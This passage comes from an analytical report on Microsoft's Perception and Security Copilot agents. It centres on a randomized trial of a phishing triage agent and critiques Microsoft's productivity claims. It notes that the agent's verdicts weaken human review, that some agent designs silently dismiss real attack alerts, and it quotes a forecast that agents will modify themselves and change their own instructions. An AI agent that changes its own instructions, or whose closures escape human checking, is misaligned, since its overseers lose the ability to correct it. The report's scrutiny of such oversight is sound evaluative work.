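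Microsoft says that Perception "asks for approval before critical actions" and logs everything the agents do. Its product page doesn't define "critical". It advises customers to set their own approval requirements, start with low-risk uses and expand automation as their confidence grows. Rod Trent (2026), in *THE PROMPT for Microsoft Security*, summed up the new pitch as "we'll work the alert, and check with you before we act." That is a firmer promise than Jakkal's "fully in control", because the check comes before the action. But if closing a false alarm doesn't count as critical, the promise doesn't cover the phishing agent's most important decision.

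Microsoft calls Perception "AI that acts" and Security Copilot "AI that assists". In March 2025, Jakkal presented the Security Copilot agents as the step beyond a chat assistant, but sixteen months later Microsoft was calling Security Copilot a chat interface.

So far Perception also does less on its own than the slogan suggests. Microsoft left autonomous repairs out of the preview that began on 3 August. Montenegro reported that reversible steps, such as isolating a computer, would come later in the year, and that riskier ones, such as patching a machine, would still need human approval. He thought this was right because the hard part is earning enough trust to let an agent act.

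Microsoft made Perception generally available in November 2026 and dropped "Project" from its name. *Microsoft Takes Perception Agentic Security Platform Out of Preview* (Kovacs, 2026) lists four blue agents and a reconnaissance agent as generally available, but no green agents. Microsoft's post on the release describes an investigation agent that *recommends* isolating a device or containing an account. One answer on the product page also states that green agents "recommend actions", although the same page elsewhere describes them as carrying out remediation. Triage and investigation can now start automatically, before an analyst opens the alert, so people have handed over more of the work of judging alerts than of acting on them.

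Microsoft's Hammad Rajjoub made bolder forecasts at the Gartner summit. He predicted that agents would choose and deploy tools by themselves within six months, improve and modify themselves within eighteen months, and change their own instructions within two years. If he spoke in June 2025, the eighteen-month deadline is December 2026. Microsoft now says that people set the priorities and guardrails in Perception.

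Forrester's verdict on Perception was mixed. It called the announcement "a major development" that promised more than single agents doing separate jobs, but warned that agents can behave differently from one run to the next and that one failure in a coordinated system can set off others. It advised customers to demand detailed records of what the agents do and to keep each agent's permissions separate and minimal. Forrester had heard good reports of the phishing agent from users, but it considered Perception much more complex and concluded that "time and practitioner experience will tell." This assessment is much more favorable than "pipe dream", but Forrester didn't say that a security operations center could run without people.

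Montenegro's main doubt was about the kind of attack in the demonstration. Flaws in a web application can be written as code, whereas many real intruders talk a help desk into resetting a password or trick someone into reading out a one-time code. Microsoft replied that the same agents could pursue stolen credentials. He found that reasonable but wanted to see it. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Project Perception Enters Public Preview* recommended treating the preview as a controlled evaluation and measuring how accurate the investigations were and how many recommendations people had to correct.

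### Where the 2025 agents ended up

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of whether the 2025 agents belong to Perception. During the preview, Microsoft's *Project Perception* said that the system "includes all security agents". The current product page no longer includes that phrase, and Microsoft now describes Perception and Security Copilot there as complementary and separately priced. Microsoft's *Unified AI Defense* says that Perception is "not a Security Copilot rebrand" and describes Security Copilot as a platform with its own agents.

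The 2025 agents as a group have not moved to Perception, though the phishing agent has the closest connection to it. Microsoft had already expanded that agent into the Security Alert Triage Agent, and Perception's blue team includes a "Triage Agent" that does the same kind of work in the same product. It is probably the same agent or its direct successor, but Microsoft's documentation still lists the older one under Security Copilot. The Purview agents more clearly remain in Purview. Their summaries began to appear in Defender in 2026, but Microsoft told customers that they would still manage the data loss agent in Purview. Perception started in Defender alone, with the other security products to follow "over time", so the Entra and Intune agents probably remain outside it for now.

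## What the phishing agent trial found

A customer deciding whether to let the phishing agent close alerts needs to know how much time it saves and how many real attacks it hides. The best evidence comes from a randomized trial by James Bono of Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025). In the trial, 167 outside security analysts sorted reported emails, some with the agent's help and some without. With the agent, analysts found far more malicious emails per minute, mostly because they could skip the emails it judged harmless. The evidence that skipping those emails doesn't reduce security is much weaker.

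### How the trial worked

Bono started with 93 randomly selected emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. Each analyst got a queue of 25 emails, had to classify each as malicious or not, and could not go back. For each email, they could open a folder of evidence that included screenshots, the text, a list of links and pictures of the linked pages.

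Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group got their emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the aware group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, and the emails it had flagged came first. The 59 in the blind group got the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

The agent made no errors on the 93 emails. Only 11 were malicious, so this doesn't prove much. An agent that catches 80 percent of malicious emails would still catch all 11 about 9 percent of the time. Bono therefore had no mistakes to show the analysts, so he added artificial ones. To create a false negative, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a suitable explanation. For example, he gave a fake Microsoft 365 email the explanation for a real one. He also created false alarms.

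Each queue held five malicious emails, four of which were flagged, and 20 harmless ones, one of which was flagged. The agent's apparent precision (the share of flagged emails that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious emails that are flagged) were therefore both 80 percent. Bono writes that these rates closely match Microsoft's internal measurements on large random samples. He told the aware group that the agent's malicious verdicts were right about 80 percent of the time and its harmless verdicts about 95 percent.

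Analysts earned between 15 and 85 dollars, depending on speed and accuracy. A correct answer was worth four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless one. Analysts could therefore expect to score more by flagging any email with more than a one-in-five chance of being malicious. This may help explain why the control group called about 35 percent of the ordinary harmless emails malicious. They were also outsiders who didn't know what normal email at Microsoft looks like, so a company's own analysts might do better.

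### Where the time goes

In normal use, analysts review only the emails the agent flags, which Bono calls the resolve-benign protocol. The aware group instead read all 25 emails, so Bono calculated the protocol's results afterward by combining the analysts' answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest.

His main measure is the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identify per minute of their time:

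- Without the agent, it is the malicious share of all reported emails, times the share of those that analysts catch, divided by the average minutes per email.
- With the agent, it is the agent's precision, times the share of its correct flags that analysts confirm, divided by the average minutes per flagged email.

If 12 percent of reported emails are malicious, an unaided analyst reads about eight emails for each malicious one. With a perfect agent, every email in the analyst's queue is malicious. The gain therefore shrinks as the malicious share rises or the agent's precision falls:

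| Malicious share | Agent's precision and recall | Malicious emails found per analyst minute, relative to no agent | Share of the gain from skipping closed emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 12% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

The headline result of 6.5 times assumes an agent that never makes mistakes. Bono calls the last row "pessimistic", but only its malicious share is unusual, since Microsoft measured 80 percent accuracy. The second row is probably the best estimate for ordinary use, and its fivefold gain is still large.

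The measure has a serious gap, though, because it doesn't include the agent's recall. An agent that flagged only the most obvious phishing emails and closed everything else could score as well as one that caught every attack.

When analysts read the whole queue, the agent saved them little time. The aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group 56.9, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper labels its times as seconds, but they are almost certainly minutes, because nobody could open a folder of evidence and reach a verdict in under three seconds. The aware group spent 53 percent more time on each malicious email.

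The control group took about 2.4 minutes to assess a harmless email, compared with Microsoft's figure of "up to 30 minutes". At the trial's pace, 100 reports would take about four hours, compared with 50 hours at 30 minutes each. Real cases take longer because nobody has gathered the evidence in advance, but savings estimates based on the 30-minute figure are probably too high.

### "550% faster"

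In November 2025 Microsoft cited Bono's trial when it announced that analysts had detected malicious emails "up to 550% faster" with the agent. In the trial, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time, an increase of 550 percent. Most of that increase came from emails they would no longer read. The trial did not measure whether analysts reached a verdict on each email sooner or discovered attacks sooner, though a reader could easily take "faster" to mean either.

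By March 2026, Microsoft had dropped the per-minute qualifier from the claim, writing that analysts using the agent "identified 6.5 times more malicious emails". The total could not have risen that much, because the control group already found 79 percent of the malicious emails. Microsoft also called the studies "independent", although Bono works there, and claimed that analysts sorted alerts up to 78 percent faster, a figure that isn't among the paper's speed results.

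Its claim of 77 percent more accurate verdicts does come from the paper. The figure is the improvement in F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it again assumes a perfect agent. If the agent is 80 percent accurate, the improvement is 48 percent and comes from fewer false alarms.

### A thousand reported emails

Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of them malicious, and the agent has 80 percent precision and recall. It flags 120 emails, of which 96 are malicious and 24 harmless. It closes the other 880, including 24 malicious ones that nobody reads. Analysts in the trial confirmed 88 percent of the agent's correct flags, so they would catch about 84 of the 96 and wrongly clear the other 12. In total, about 36 malicious emails get through.

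Without the agent, analysts who catch 79 percent of malicious emails would find about 95 and need some 39 hours at the trial's pace. With the agent, the work would take six or seven hours. The customer would save about 32 hours but miss 11 more malicious emails.

That may be a good trade for a team that would otherwise leave most reports unread, but it is a worse one for a team that now reads them all, because a single stolen password can cost far more than 32 hours of work.

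### Whether recall fell

Bono asked whether recall with the agent would stay close to the manual result, for example within 3 percentage points. When the agent was 80 percent accurate, average recall was 0.70, compared with 0.79 in the control group. The least experienced analysts tended to have higher recall, and the aware group had fewer of them, so Bono adjusted for experience. The adjustment reduced the gap from 9 points to 4, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.497).

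He concluded that the productivity gains "imply no protection costs", but the result doesn't support this. A non-significant result means only that the difference couldn't be distinguished from zero, and in a trial of this size it couldn't be distinguished from a 10-point loss either. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of roughly 16 points to a gain of 8. To show that recall stayed within the band, the whole interval would have to fit inside it, and even the central estimate lies outside.

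With a perfect agent, recall rose significantly, to 0.88. Based on the unadjusted averages, an agent would have to catch about 90 percent of malicious emails for the combined system to match analysts working alone.

### When analysts trust the agent

The trial also tested whether people notice the agent's mistakes. The aware group doesn't seem to have simply accepted the agent's verdict on emails it flagged. They still wrongly agreed with 54 percent of its false alarms, but 48 percent of the control group made the same mistake unprompted, and the difference wasn't significant. The extra time the aware group spent on malicious emails also suggests that they were investigating.

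The aware group was much less careful with emails the agent called harmless. It missed 46 percent of the malicious emails that the agent had wrongly labeled harmless, while the control group missed 17 percent. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the rates represent about 26 of 56 people and 9 of 52, but the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The order of the queue may explain some of the difference, because the aware group saw these emails after the flagged ones, in a long run of mostly harmless mail. The blind group could have separated the effect of the order from that of the verdict, but Bono's comparison of errors leaves it out.

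Bono takes this result as support for the resolve-benign protocol. If analysts mostly agree with the agent's harmless verdicts, having them read those emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. In the example above, analysts who saw the verdicts and read all 880 closed emails would spend about 26 hours to catch about 13 of the 24 malicious ones, or about two hours for each one caught.

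A critic can read the same numbers as a warning that the agent's verdict made the human check worse in exactly the cases where the agent was wrong. People who hadn't seen a verdict caught 83 percent of these emails, which would be about 20 of the 24. For this agent, Jakkal's promise that teams stay "fully in control" depends on people being able to correct it afterward, and they are less likely to do so once they have read its explanation.

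Bono is right that rereading everything is a poor use of analysts' time, but his result shows only that human review is weak when analysts can see the agent's verdict. A team could give analysts a random sample of closed emails with the verdicts hidden. In the example, 100 emails would take about four hours to review and contain two or three malicious ones. Results collected over several months would be enough to estimate how many attacks the agent misses. Analysts might catch fewer than 83 percent, though, because Bono made his false negatives from emails the agent had recognized as malicious, and the ones it really misses are probably harder for people too.

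The trial also didn't test emails written to manipulate the agent, or the cloud and identity alerts the agent has since begun to handle. Microsoft mentions the agent's "controlled evaluations" at the top of the documentation for the expanded version, but Bono's results apply only to email.

### Microsoft's other agents

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025) describes a similar Microsoft trial of the conditional access agent. In it, 162 freelance identity administrators were given four tasks, such as merging overlapping policies and planning the rollout of a new one. Those with the agent scored 48 percent higher overall and needed 43 percent less time to reach the same accuracy.

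Microsoft advertised a larger number, "up to 204% greater accuracy" in finding missing Zero Trust policies, which are rules that make users and devices prove they should have access. On that task the average F1 score rose from 0.15 to 0.46, so administrators with the agent still did poorly. The trial used simulated data for a small organization, though Microsoft described the measurement as coming from "enterprise environments". Bono and colleagues write that they didn't measure overreliance on the agent, an important omission because the agent's main safeguard is an administrator who approves its suggestions.

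Evidence from live use mostly measures time saved. Microsoft's customer story about St. Luke's University Health Network reports that the phishing agent saves nearly 200 hours a month by closing thousands of false alarms, while the March 2026 post puts the figure at more than 200. Neither account gives the number of real attacks among the closed alerts. The same post describes a telecommunications company whose Purview agent sorted over 40,000 data loss alerts in 90 days and picked out the most critical 10 percent, but it doesn't report what was in the other 90 percent. The favorable user reports from Forrester have the same limitation.

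*Charting the Future of SOC* (Liu, Bharadwaja and Kumar, 2025) reports that agents work on 75 percent of the phishing and malware incidents in the analysts' queue at Microsoft's own managed security service, and that the team resolves incidents nearly 72 percent faster. Before relying on an agent, the team runs it alongside human analysts in "dark mode" and compares the results. People continue to review the agent's work after that.

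The most informative live figures are for a different agent, which looks for attacks that existing alerts have missed. Freitas and Gharib (2026), in *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, collected 1,088 customer grades of its alerts from 208 organizations over 120 days, and 80.1 percent of the graded alerts were correct. Customers can grade only the alerts they see, so this measures precision, not recall. In an offline test, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 raised the agent's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.78. The phishing agent may have improved in the same way since 2025, so customers need a current measurement of its recall.

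Older studies of Security Copilot are now mainly of historical interest. In *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, Bono, Grana and Xu (2024) found that organizations resolved incidents about 30 percent faster three months after adopting the chat assistant. They couldn't rule out other causes, such as a bigger security budget. Microsoft still lists a 30 percent reduction in resolution time among Security Copilot's measured results, alongside the agents' results.

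### Tests outside Microsoft

Amazon Web Services tested its own incident-response agent on 794 simulated cloud incidents. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent detected 97.1 percent of real attacks and rejected 73.4 percent of false alarms. For experienced human analysts, the paper gives ranges of 85 to 90 percent for detection and 70 to 80 percent for rejecting false alarms, but these come from operational data, not from analysts working on the same cases.

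Cloud incidents differ from emails, but if Amazon's rates applied to the 1,000 reported emails, three or four malicious ones would stay closed instead of 24, and analysts would receive about 234 harmless ones instead of 24. Many customers would probably prefer that balance, because missed attacks harm them more than false alarms do.

In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts from a simulated company network, 225 of them related to an attack. All five used GPT-4.1, and each dismissed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong, and they investigated no more thoroughly before dismissing an alert than before passing it on.

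The researchers then built a design in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. Dismissing an alert requires stronger evidence. The design missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts, slightly more than the 18 percent that were real. It may do worse on other alerts, because the researchers tested it on the same ones that had revealed the earlier designs' faults, and nearly all the attack alerts involved two kinds of web scanning. In an example from Bono's paper, the phishing agent cleared a newsletter partly because it found no evidence of phishing and partly because of the branding and unsubscribe options, which an attacker can copy.

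Newer models also help. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on investigating incidents and sorting alerts. They found that GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, both since overtaken, did much better than earlier models but still had plenty of room to improve.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), a field study at a university, followed six analysts who used an AI companion on 108 real tickets. The companion investigated each alert and drafted a report, but a person still had to sign off and close the ticket. The researchers estimate that it saved its heaviest users 30 to 50 percent of their time. This is less than Bono's figures, but no alert was left unread.

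The analysts reused at least part of the companion's text in 91 percent of tickets and kept its verdict in 67 percent. Many of the changes were from uncertain to harmless. The analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain alerts this way, often because they knew what was normal on a campus network. They changed none of the companion's 38 harmless verdicts to malicious. The companion may have been right every time, or the analysts may have trusted it as Bono's analysts did, but the study had no independent check of the verdicts to settle this.
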